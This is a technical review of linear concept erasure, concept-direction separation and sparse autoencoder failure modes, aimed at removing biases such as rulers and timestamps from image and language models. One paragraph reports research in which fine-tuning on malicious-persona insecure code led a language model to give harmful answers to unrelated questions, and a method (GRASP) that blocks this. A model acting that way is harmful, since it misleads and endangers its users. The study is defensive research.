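*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLICE (later called SPLINCE), which adds a second requirement to LEACE that the covariance between the activations and the task label stay unchanged. In the running example, SPLICE multiplies the remaining signal by 1.21, so that images with and without a box again differ by 1 on average. This scaling also makes a timestamp lower the second number by 0.48 instead of 0.4.

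This can help if the later layers stay fixed, because they were trained on signals of the original strength. Holstege and colleagues report better results with SPLICE than with LEACE on data about professions and gender, and in language models whose later layers they couldn't retrain. But they also proved that the advantage disappears if one trains a new linear classifier without a penalty on large weights. Projection along the pattern, LEACE and SPLICE all remove the same direction. The new classifier can rescale the remaining signal but can't recover what was removed, so it makes the same predictions after any of the three. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that SPLICE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers.

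He and colleagues instead developed task-conditional LEACE, which requires equal averages only among images with the same task label. In the running example, it leaves the box signal unchanged and replaces the timestamp signal with its average among images with the same box status (0.56 with a box, 0.12 without).

| Image contains | Original | Projection | LEACE | Task-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
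| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.20, 0.08) | (0.12, 0) |
| Timestamp only | (1, 0) | (0.14, −0.34) | (0.20, −0.32) | (0.12, 0) |
| Box only | (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.86) | (0.20, 1.08) | (0.56, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (−0.21, 0.52) | (0.20, 0.68) | (0.56, 1) |

After the task-conditional erasure, a timestamp makes no difference among images with the same box status. A classifier can still guess that an image with a box is more likely to have a timestamp, but this correlation comes from the data and isn't a fault in the network. Someone who only wants the network to stop using timestamps doesn't need to hide it.

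On the chest X-rays, the linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.865 after this method and 0.731 after LEACE. Both methods left the tube about equally detectable among images with the same diagnosis. But the advantage depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity portraits, the method clearly helped only in the most strongly correlated third, and the average benefit wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the most weakly correlated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, possibly because it can remove two directions instead of one.

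### Concepts that always occur together

All these methods fail if the timestamp and the box always appear together. The only activations in the data are then (0, 0) and (1, 1). The network might store the timestamp along (1, 0) and the box along (0, 1), or the other way round. Every image would have the same activation and labels either way, so any method that uses only this data must remove the same direction in both cases. If it removes the timestamp correctly in one case, it removes the box in the other.

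LEACE would erase both objects because their patterns are identical. SPLICE has no solution because it can't both erase and preserve the same direction. Task-conditional LEACE has no images with the same box status to compare.

The loss grows steadily as the correlation approaches this limit. He and colleagues derived a formula for it, assuming that scores are normally distributed with equal spread. For example, a linear classifier might separate diseased from healthy images with an AUROC of 0.90 when both have the bias or both lack it. After global erasure, its AUROC for separating diseased images with the bias from healthy images without it would be 0.78 in the running example, where the share of images with a box differs by 40 percentage points. It would be 0.62 with the 77-point difference in the chest X-rays, and 0.5 under perfect correlation.

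Without noise, a single counterexample is enough to separate the directions of the timestamp and the box. An image with a box and no timestamp has the activation (0, 1), which gives the direction of the box, and subtracting it from (1, 1) gives the direction of the timestamp. One can also fit the timestamp CAV only on images without a box. Kumar and colleagues similarly trained a clean concept classifier on examples with a single task label.

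Real activations are noisy, so one counterexample is rarely enough. If each of m units has independent noise of size σ, the average of n counterexamples has a total error of about σ√(m/n). The chest X-ray experiment had about 100 training images with a tube and no collapsed lung, and activations of 768 units, so the error is about 2.8σ. The fitted direction is accurate only if the tube moves the activation by considerably more than that. Among images without a collapsed lung, a linear classifier detected tubes slightly better after task-conditional LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608), which He and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples.

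Without counterexamples, a method needs an assumption about how the two concepts differ. In one dataset used by Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, every example contains insecure code written as if by a malicious programmer. Training a language model on this dataset teaches it to write such code, but also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers assume that the malicious persona changes the model's weights in the same direction in every example, while a varied task spreads its changes over many weaker directions.

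Their method, GRASP, first trains the model normally and finds the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix it adjusts. It then discards that training and starts again, removing the part of each update that lies along this direction. GRASP blocks only new changes, so whatever the original model already stored along the direction remains. In a 32-billion-parameter model, GRASP removed all the harmful answers and kept 98% of the coding performance that normal training achieves. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced harmful answers about fivefold.

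GRASP has to act while the model is learning the bias, so it can't repair a skin classifier that already relies on rulers. It could also stop the model from learning the task if the task changes the weights more strongly and consistently than the bias does, because the strongest direction would then belong to the task.

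## Can concept directions be separated without a sparse autoencoder?

Methods simpler than a sparse autoencoder can separate concept directions when the overlap comes from the example images. Researchers can penalize overlap while they fit the CAVs, choose more balanced examples, or fit several concepts together. If the network stores two concepts along overlapping directions, forcing their CAVs apart makes the CAVs less accurate. Retraining the network can give a concept its own direction, but researchers have mostly tested this on small or simple problems.

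### The orthogonality loss

Erogullari and colleagues fit the CAVs of all labelled concepts together instead of one at a time. Their loss is

loss = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where L_CAV is the usual loss for fitting patterns, CCᵀ is the table of cosines between all the CAVs, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second term is therefore the sum of the squared cosines between different CAVs. With α = 0, the method gives ordinary CAVs. With a huge α, it gives orthogonal vectors that may have little to do with the concepts. A further weight, β, multiplies the cosines of chosen pairs before the squaring, so β = 100 makes the penalty on those pairs 10,000 times as large. A β below 1 relaxes it.

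In the running example, this recovers the network's own directions exactly. The ordinary timestamp CAV tilts 22° towards the box, and the box CAV tilts 23° towards the timestamp. If the penalty makes them exactly orthogonal and the pattern loss determines how far each one turns, they end up at the network's directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The same holds for any two concepts that a layer stores orthogonally and adds together, however strong each one is, unless they always occur together. Fitting both CAVs at once matters, because turning only the timestamp CAV in the earlier example gave (1, −0.43), which was no better than the CAV it replaced.

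If the timestamp and the box always occur together, both ordinary CAVs are (1, 1). Every pair of perpendicular vectors in the plane then has the same loss, so the starting point of the fit determines which vector becomes the "timestamp".

### Tests on faces and birds

Erogullari and colleagues tested the loss in VGG16 and ResNet18 networks. One pair of networks learned to recognize blond hair in CelebA, with CAVs for 40 labelled attributes. The other pair learned to sort the cartoon birds in FunnyBirds into 50 classes. In that dataset, 70% of the birds with a given beak had a matching tail, and the rest had one of two other tails. After 300 rounds of fine-tuning, the CAVs were orthogonal or nearly orthogonal in all four networks. Their average AUROC for detecting the concepts usually rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting value.

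A wide range of α values seems to work. Tests with VGG16 on CelebA started from random CAVs and covered values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Between about 10⁻⁴ and 1, the CAVs became orthogonal and their average AUROC was slightly higher than without the penalty. Above that range, the AUROC dropped sharply.

Among individual concepts, "pale skin" gained the most AUROC and "young" lost the most, while "black hair" barely changed even though its CAV also became more orthogonal to the others. Some attributes associated with women gained AUROC and others lost it, and the same was true of attributes associated with men.

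It is hard to tell from this whether the CAV for "young" got worse. Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC as a proxy for a correct direction, but when activations are noisy, a CAV that also responds to a co-occurring concept can be the better detector, as in the earlier example of the noisy filter. With the same noise, the average scores with and without a timestamp are 2.50 standard deviations apart along the network's own timestamp direction and 2.56 apart along the tilted CAV (1, 0.4), so correcting the tilt slightly lowers detection accuracy. The CAV for "young" may no longer benefit from responding to a co-occurring concept, or the penalty may have turned it away from the correct direction.

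The directions for some pairs of attributes should not be orthogonal. For example, CelebA has labels for both "goatee" and "no beard", and a good direction for one should point partly against the other. A small β can exempt such pairs, but someone has to choose which pairs to exempt.

### Adding a necktie and removing a timestamp

Erogullari and colleagues tested the new CAVs by editing portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that compresses a portrait into numbers and can generate a new portrait from them. They moved these numbers along the CAV for "necktie". Moving along the ordinary CAV added a necktie but also a mustache and eyeglasses, while moving along the orthogonalized one added the necktie and changed the rest of the portrait much less. They judged this from example portraits, so it isn't clear how often the edit succeeds.

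The removal test is closer to bias correction. It used a VGG16 trained to recognize blond hair, with timestamps added to 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others. P-ClArC, the projection method described earlier, then removed the timestamp. The white boxes appeared in the same proportions as in the running example, and the penalty used α = 1 and β = 100.

The uncorrected network did poorly when every test portrait had a timestamp. Projection along the ordinary CAV helped only slightly and greatly reduced accuracy on clean portraits. With the orthogonalized CAV, the network did well on both sets. In this test, separating the CAVs made it possible to correct the bias while avoiding most of the loss of accuracy on clean portraits.

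The main source of that damage was probably the timestamp CAV's overlap with blond hair, not with the box. If 15% of the portraits show blond hair, then 93% of the portraits with a timestamp show it, compared with 10% of those without. If the network stored the concepts orthogonally and with equal strength, the ordinary timestamp CAV would contain the blond-hair direction with a weight of 0.84, about twice the box's 0.4. Projection along this CAV would erase much of what the network needs for its task. The penalty turned the timestamp CAV away from the blond-hair direction because "blond hair" was one of the 40 labelled attributes.

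This is encouraging for medical images, where a label for the disease usually exists. But a single CAV for "melanoma" combines many signs, and making the ruler CAV orthogonal to it doesn't protect each sign separately. The penalty also has no effect on unlabelled concepts. For example, if ragged outlines are unlabelled and often appear beside rulers, the ruler CAV can still be mixed with the concept of ragged outlines.

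### When the network's own directions overlap

The toy layer from the start of this report stores rulers along (1, 0) and ragged outlines along (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the two are equally common and uncorrelated in the example images, so the ordinary CAVs match these directions exactly. Forcing the CAVs to be orthogonal turns each one 18° away from its correct direction. The new ruler CAV is (0.95, −0.32), and an outline of strength 1 still scores 0.32 on it.

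Projecting out the orthogonalized CAV does less damage than projecting out the ordinary one, but it also removes less of the bias. Projecting out the ordinary ruler CAV removes a ruler completely but lowers the readout of an outline from 1 to 0.64. With the orthogonalized CAV, that readout falls only to 0.90, but a ruler still adds 0.30 to the outline readout, half as much as before projection.

Removing the ruler without changing the outline requires one vector for reading and another for subtracting. Reading with (1, −0.75) gives an outline a score of 0, so subtracting the ruler's score along (1, 0) removes the ruler and leaves the outline intact. This readout is 25% noisier than reading along (1, 0), and the noise grows as the two concept directions get closer. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) takes this approach in vision networks. Its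 method learns a filter and a signal vector for each concept and penalizes overlap between one concept's filter and the signal vectors of other concepts. LEACE also reads with one vector and subtracts along another.

Orthogonality can also be a harmless convention. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) splits a concept's direction in a language model into a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to each context. It keeps the two parts orthogonal without assuming that the true parts are. This loses no information because the two vectors together still span the same plane. But when someone uses a bias CAV alone, there is no second vector to compensate for an error in its direction.

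How much this matters depends on the network. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 between the directions of different concepts in the image encoders it tested, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Making two directions with such low similarity orthogonal would turn each by about 3°. But the directions for a ruler and a ragged outline may well overlap more than the average pair.

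### What the alternatives need

The orthogonality loss needs labels for each concept it separates, and it assumes that the network stores those concepts in orthogonal directions. The alternatives have different requirements.

| Method | Labels or data | Change to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced examples | Images with every combination of the concepts | None |
| Discriminative classifier (filter) | Labels for the bias, and enough images with only one of the concepts | None |
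| Joint regression | Labels for every correlated concept | None |
| Concept whitening | Example images of each concept | One layer replaced, brief retraining |
| Concept anchoring | A few labelled examples | Training from the start |
| Editing CLIP's weights | No images, but a matching text encoder | Some weights changed |

Filters are better for detecting a concept than for removing it. The other methods are meant to find or create a direction that could also work for removal.

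### Balanced examples and joint fits

A balanced set contains the same number of images of each combination of concepts. In the running example, the rarest combination is a box without a timestamp, which appears in 80 of the 1,000 images. Taking 80 images of each of the four combinations gives 320 images in which the two objects are uncorrelated, and the difference of means gives the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Unlike the orthogonality loss, balancing also works if the network's directions overlap. For the toy layer with rulers and outlines, it would give (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

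The rarest combination of concepts limits the size of a balanced set. In the chest X-rays of the previous section, only 170 of 19,237 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so a balanced set could have at most 680 images, 170 for each of the four combinations. The number of combinations also doubles with each added concept, so 40 yes-or-no attributes have about a trillion. Balancing is therefore practical for one bias and a few signs of disease, or for artificial images such as the coloured shapes that Nicolson and colleagues released so that others could build custom example sets.

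Sometimes the missing combination of concepts barely exists. To check which concepts a network used to estimate age from brain scans, *ICON decomposition* built test sets in which a concept was no longer correlated with age. This worked for six of eight concepts. One of the two exceptions was employment status, because the youngest age groups contained no retired people.

Retraining on balanced data can also change the network itself. The same paper describes a network that distinguished binge drinkers from other people by their brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. After the network was retrained on data in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The retraining stopped the network from using sex as a shortcut, but it also showed that the network had learned little else that predicted drinking.

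Joint regression uses all the images instead of discarding most of them. A difference of means is equivalent to regressing the activations on one concept's label. Joint regression includes the other concepts' labels too, so it estimates how the activations change with each concept when the others are held fixed. If the layer's activations are a sum of concept directions, this recovers the true directions whatever the angles between them. It needs the same labels as the orthogonality loss but doesn't assume that the directions are orthogonal. Erogullari and colleagues compared their CAVs only with CAVs fitted separately, so it is unclear whether the orthogonality loss has any advantage over joint regression.

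A sparse autoencoder might have an advantage over regression when two concepts are strongly correlated, because the regression estimates then become unreliable. A correlation of r between two labels multiplies the variance of the estimates by 1/(1 − r²). This factor is 1.2 for the correlation of 0.42 in the running example, but about 10 for a correlation of 0.95. Assuming that the concept directions are orthogonal, for example, can make the estimates more stable if the assumption is roughly true.

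*ICON decomposition*, which shares two authors with the orthogonality loss paper, says that forcing CAVs to be orthogonal fixes only "one symptom" of analysing concepts one at a time. Its method analyses all the labelled concepts and the outcome together, and calculates how much of a layer's variation each one explains. Where two explain the same variation, the method attributes it to the stronger one. The researchers tested this on a skin classifier trained on images without the black microscope surround. They added the surround to test images, mostly of melanoma, so that its correlation with melanoma reached 0.94. ICON still attributed less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers to the surround, while an ordinary linear classifier attributed up to 12% to it.

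That makes ICON useful for checking whether a network relies on a bias. But its rule for shared variation could understate a faint bias that appears beside a strong sign of disease. The paper also leaves for future work whether removal along ICON's directions causes less damage.

### Separating concepts without labels

Without labels, a method needs other information to tell which directions belong to which concept. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) worked out conditions that guarantee such a method will find the true concepts. Principal component analysis, which looks for orthogonal directions with uncorrelated readouts, is guaranteed to succeed if the concepts are uncorrelated, vary by different amounts and lie along orthogonal directions. Leemann and colleagues consider the last condition "rather unlikely in practice".

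They proposed looking instead for directions that respond to different pixels. They tested this method and a related one on pictures of geometric shapes in which two of six properties were correlated. One of the two methods gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases, while principal component analysis always did worse than the network's original axes. In a classifier trained on similar pictures, the pixel method again did best when properties were correlated, but it scored only 0.39 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 means complete separation.

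A ruler usually lies beside a mole, so the two affect different pixels. Extra brightness also changes the mole's pixels, which violates the assumption.

### Giving a concept its own axis

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) introduces concept whitening, which gives each chosen concept its own axis in the network. It replaces one normalization layer with a module that whitens the activations and then rotates them until images of "airplane", for example, score highly on the "airplane" axis. The concept images can come from a separate dataset. Adding the module to a trained network took only one more pass through the training data, and scene-recognition accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original.

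In a standard ResNet18, activations from images of different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74, compared with 0.05 after whitening. Part of the 0.74 may come from an average activation that all images share, which a difference of means would cancel anyway. Chen and colleagues also report that the ratio of similarity between concepts to similarity within them fell from 0.94 to 0.35. However, an axis can only represent what its layer has computed. For example, the "airplane" axis in the second layer picked out white or grey objects on a blue background.

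Whitening pushes correlated concepts apart, as the earlier table of cosines showed. In the running example, if the earlier layers stay fixed, a box lowers the readout of the "timestamp" axis by about a fifth as much as a timestamp raises it. Whitening on balanced data would avoid this.

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) reserve a direction for a concept from the start of training. They trained small networks to compress colours into four or five numbers and rebuild the colours from those numbers. An extra loss term pulled examples labelled "red" towards the first axis. About 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough, even with some wrong labels.

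Projecting out that axis damaged red but not cyan, lime or purple. Deleting the weights for the axis damaged cyan as much as red, because training had not kept cyan off the axis. When Fraser and Wielopolski also pushed all colours away from the axis early in training, deletion affected red but not cyan. These results come from the best of 60 networks for each design, and how selectively deletion worked varied considerably between runs.

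The experiment doesn't test correlated concepts, since the training colours were random and red didn't tend to occur with anything else. In a skin classifier, many of the images that show rulers also show melanomas, so pulling them towards a "ruler" axis could also put signs of melanoma on that axis. The method also requires someone to know about the bias before training. A later summary of the work, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, names transformers as the most pressing next test.

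### Editing CLIP without any images

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) use no example images, which avoids the problem of biased ones. They edit CLIP, a model that places images and their captions in a shared space. Because the space is shared, words can describe directions in CLIP's image network. For each attention head (a component that moves information between parts of an image), they take the matrix that determines what the head passes on and split it into 64 pairs of directions using singular value decomposition. Each pair has one direction that the head reads from its input, one that it writes to its output, and a strength called a singular value.

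They describe each written direction with a few phrases from a large dictionary of concepts. To remove a bias, they have a language model pick the directions whose descriptions concern that bias. They then set those directions' singular values to zero, which requires no retraining.

The test used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds don't match the birds' habitats. The worst group is the combination of bird type and background with the lowest accuracy.

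| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole attention heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The gain is large, and removing random directions doesn't produce it. But an older method, which uses images to choose whole heads to remove, achieved most of the same gain. The finer separation added 0.9 percentage points overall and 2.6 in the worst group.

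The decomposition makes the directions that a head writes orthogonal, even if the concepts in the network are not. One direction matched both "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", so deleting it to remove a wintry background could also affect the recognition of coats. The links that CLIP learned from its training images also remain in its weights.

Some concepts are harder to remove than backgrounds. When Gentile and colleagues tried to make CLIP return safe pictures for unsafe text queries, the success rate rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%. A model trained for this purpose reached 46.3%. An ordinary skin classifier also has no text encoder to describe its directions, so this method would need another way to find the direction for rulers.

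## How does a sparse autoencoder separate concepts, and when does it fail?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each of a network's activations from only a few of them. If concepts often appear separately, giving each concept its own direction usually produces the lowest training loss, so the SAE can find these directions without labels. The directions can overlap, and the SAE is meant to identify them without removing that overlap from the network. It can fail if it has too few latents (the units that each correspond to one learned direction), if too many or too few latents are active at once, or if two concepts nearly always occur together. Even with enough latents, the sparsity penalty can favour solutions in which a concept's latent stays inactive on some examples of that concept.

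### Encoder, code and decoder

The encoder turns an activation h into a code z, a list with one number for each latent:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c).

Each row of W reads one latent from the activation, and b and c are learned constants. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions to rebuild the activation:

h′ = b + Σ_i z_i d_i,

where d_i is the decoder direction of latent i. An SAE usually has several times as many latents as the layer has units. Training minimizes

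loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ_i z_i.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total activity of the latents. The decoder directions have length 1 because training could otherwise lengthen them and shrink the code, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

The penalty also makes active latents too weak. If a single latent with value z explains an activation of strength f, the loss is (f − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = f − λ/2. Top-K SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. Instead, they keep the k largest latents for each input and set the rest to zero, which fixes L0, the average number of active latents per input, at k.

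### Recovering two overlapping directions

The toy layer stores rulers along (1, 0) and ragged outlines along (0.6, 0.8). Of 1,000 images, 70 contain only a ruler, 70 only a ragged outline, 30 both and 830 neither, and each concept has strength 1 whenever it is present. Many pairs of decoder directions, including the layer's two axes, can rebuild all these activations perfectly, so training favors the pair with the lowest sparsity penalty.

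| Image contains | Activation | Code with the true directions | Code with the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler only | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Outline only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1, 1 | 1.6, 0.8 |

Over all images, the codes add up to 200 with the true directions and 240 with the axes. No other pair of directions that rebuilds the activations perfectly gives a total as low as 200, because the codes for an activation of length 1 add up to at least 1, and to exactly 1 only if a decoder direction matches that activation.

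A difference-in-means CAV would do slightly worse here than the SAE, although it uses labels. Ragged outlines appear in 30% of the images with a ruler and 8% of those without, so the ruler CAV tilts 9° towards the outline direction. The SAE avoids this tilt because 140 images contain only a ruler or only ragged outlines, and their activations lie exactly along the true directions.

The matching encoder rows are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The first is the readout used earlier to remove a ruler without damaging the outline, and setting the ruler latent to zero has the same effect. The SAE helps only if its encoder is used too, because the two decoder directions overlap as much as before, and projecting out the ruler's decoder direction would still damage the outline.

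### Conditions for recovery

Sparsity is an assumption about the data, and separating concepts without labels requires some such assumption. Suppose two concepts are present in every image, with independent strengths that follow the same bell curve. If the network stores them in perpendicular directions, the activations form a round cloud, and any other perpendicular pair of directions describes it equally well. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible in general without assumptions about both the model and the data. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies this point to SAEs.

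The concepts must also sometimes occur separately. If rulers and ragged outlines always occurred together in the toy layer, a single latent along (0.89, 0.45) could reconstruct each image containing them with a penalty of 1.79, compared with 2 for separate latents. The penalty would then favour merging the concepts even if the SAE had unused latents.

How often they must occur apart is less clear. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that the data determine the feature directions, up to splitting a feature into parts, under these conditions:

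- each sample contains only a few features;
- features are reasonably strong when present;
- their directions are nearly orthogonal;
- among samples with one feature, the share that also contains any particular other feature is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

In an experiment with 256 features in 48 dimensions, their algorithm recovered far fewer features as this share approached 1/√256, or about 6%. In the chest X-rays described earlier, 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung.

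An SAE can still recover features that are more common than that threshold. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on 50 correlated artificial features, the most common of which was present in 34.5% of the samples. The threshold for 50 features would be 14%, yet an SAE with the right L0 recovered all 50. The features were orthogonal and in a 100-dimensional space, which probably made the task much easier.

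*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs trained separately on the same data will find nearly the same directions and codes under three conditions. Their reconstruction error must be low, decoder directions that are active together must be nearly orthogonal, and the samples must be varied enough, which requires, among other things, that no two latents are always active together. An SAE can in principle recover directions with any overlap, but this guarantee weakens as the overlap grows. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the directions match real concepts, since both SAEs could merge tubes and collapsed lungs into one latent.

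Sparsity also matters because an SAE's encoder is very simple. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied features that overlap only negatively, such as the three arrows at 120 degrees described earlier. They showed that reusing the decoder directions as the encoder is an optimal solution for such features, but recovers them fully only when they are extremely sparse. When the features have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for example, this encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation, but a better encoder could have returned those numbers. The result doesn't cover concepts that overlap positively, like rulers and ragged outlines. For these, an encoder that reused the decoder directions would assign the ruler a strength of 0.6 in an image with only an outline.

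Finally, the encoder has to suit how concepts are arranged in the layer's activation space. Each latent of a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. A Top-K SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each input, which allows it to separate concepts by angle. But k is the same for every input, even though some concepts take up more dimensions than others.

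Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial clusters of activations. In two dimensions, ReLU latents identified a cluster far from the origin perfectly (an F1 score of 1), but scored at most 0.5 on a cluster near the origin that no straight line could separate from the rest. SpaDE, an SAE they designed to measure distances from learned points, scored 1 on both clusters. A faint bias concept might resemble the cluster near the origin. In 128 dimensions, Top-K SAEs reconstructed a cluster well only if k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. Each input belonged to only one cluster, so the tests don't show how any of these encoders handles concepts that occur together.

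All these SAEs treat concepts as directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that an SAE needs a group of latents to capture a concept with a curved shape, such as the ring of months in the bag-of-words network.

### Hedging

An SAE with fewer latents than the network has features can't give each feature its own latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that a latent then mixes in part of any correlated feature that has no latent. They demonstrated this with two orthogonal features and an SAE with one latent.

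The difference-of-means formula for CAVs explains the pattern. Suppose the latent is active exactly when feature 1 is present, with the same strength each time. The decoder direction with the lowest reconstruction error is then

w_1 + [P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)] w_2.

| P(2 given 1) | P(2 without 1) | Predicted share of feature 2 | Result in the trained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | No mixing |
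| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About a quarter |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive share, but none with a strong penalty |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative share, even with a strong penalty |

A strong penalty helps in the third row because a latent with a positive share of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 appears alone, which adds to the penalty. A negative share causes no extra firing, so the penalty doesn't discourage it. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features in the third and fourth cases.

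Chanin and colleagues also plotted the loss as they turned the latent gradually from feature 1 to feature 2, using data in which feature 2 never appeared without feature 1. The loss was always lowest at a mixture of the two. When feature 1 appeared alone in 30% of the samples and with feature 2 in 10%, a pure latent for feature 1 had an average squared error of 0.10. By calculation, the best mixture contained 0.30 of feature 2 for each unit of feature 1 and had an error of 0.07. With the percentages swapped, mixing lowered the error from 0.30 to 0.05. Better training can't prevent mixing, because the mixed latent has the lower loss.

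Researchers looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and measuring how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. The effect was largest in narrow SAEs but still present at 65,536 latents, the widest they tried. In one example, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

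If ragged outlines had no latent of their own, hedging would mix some of their direction into a "ruler" latent. Removing that latent would then weaken the evidence for melanoma, much as removing a contaminated CAV does. Band-aids never appear beside melanomas in the ISIC archive, so a "band-aid" latent could instead include a negative component along the direction for a sign of melanoma. Removing that latent from an image would then strengthen the evidence for melanoma.

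### Absorption

Adding latents reduces hedging but makes another failure, absorption, more likely. In absorption, the latent for a general concept doesn't activate on some inputs that contain the concept, because a more specific latent represents it instead. For example, the concept "actress" appears only with the concept "female", so the "actress" latent can represent both while the "female" latent stays inactive.

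Shi and colleagues use a small example to explain why training favors absorption. Feature 1 is general, feature 2 appears only when feature 1 does, and their directions w_1 and w_2 are orthogonal. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption.

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | w_1 − δw_2 | w_1 |
| Specific | w_2 | w_2 + δw_1 |

When both features are present, the code is (1 − δ, 1), and the decoder reconstructs w_1 + w_2 exactly for any δ. The code's entries sum to 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent is inactive and the specific latent reconstructs both directions. Even if the penalty accounts for the greater length of the specific latent's decoder direction, it falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1.

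Shi and colleagues also describe an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One latent detected words that begin with S fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81) but did not activate on "short", where a latent for that specific word activated instead. Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the word's first letter, while switching off any other latent had little effect. Across many SAEs, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, and it increased with the number of latents and with sparsity. These rates come from a single spelling task and depend on thresholds the researchers chose by hand.

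A "female" latent with this fault would miss texts about actresses. If an annotator ranked texts by the latent's activity, these would come last even though they contain the bias concept. Setting the latent to zero would leave gender information in those texts, and also removing the "actress" latent would erase the profession along with the gender. The examples that activate the "female" latent most strongly wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all be correct.

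Latents can also fail to activate on their concept even when no concept is a special case of another. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) traces some cases to features stored in opposite directions and others to competition between latents in poorly trained Top-K SAEs. In a toy experiment, Shi and colleagues examined 22 features whose directions an SAE had matched with cosines above 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, two of the matching latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a degraded SAE. A latent can therefore fail to detect a concept even when its decoder direction closely matches the concept's.

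### Splitting and combined latents

A wider SAE can replace one latent with several more selective ones. This is useful if the network distinguishes the cases that the new latents separate, but a latent can also split when the network doesn't. In an example from Shi and colleagues, where the data form two round clusters in 100 dimensions, an SAE with 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower loss than the best SAE with two latents, over a wide range of penalties. In the language model GPT-2 small, a property with two possible values was spread over at least ten latents, each of which responded to a small set of prompts, with little overlap between the sets.

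If an SAE splits "ruler" in this way, removing only the clearest ruler latent will correct only some of the images. Correcting the rest requires finding the whole group, and removing a latent that doesn't belong to it may remove something other than the ruler.

SAEs can also create latents for combinations, such as a "red triangle" latent alongside "red" and "triangle". In the toy layer, a third latent along (0.89, 0.45) would lower the sparsity penalty for an image with both a ruler and a ragged outline from 2 to 1.79. The SAE would then represent such images with the combined latent alone. Removing the "ruler" latent would leave the bias in these images, and removing the combined latent would also erase the outline, which is a sign of the disease.

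### The wrong number of active latents

Even an SAE with enough latents can mix concepts if too few latents can be active at once. In one of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, an average of two out of five features were present at a time. An SAE with an L0 (the average number of active latents) of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, four latents each mixed in part of the fifth feature, positively if that feature was positively correlated with the latent's own feature and negatively if the correlation was negative.

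In the model with 50 features, the correct L0 was 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed concepts, while at 18 many latents were still correct. Yet at 5, the trained SAE had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than an SAE that used the true directions (4.88), so choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction at a given sparsity can mean choosing one that mixes concepts. Starting training with too high an L0 and lowering it was also safer than the reverse, because SAEs that started too low never fully recovered.

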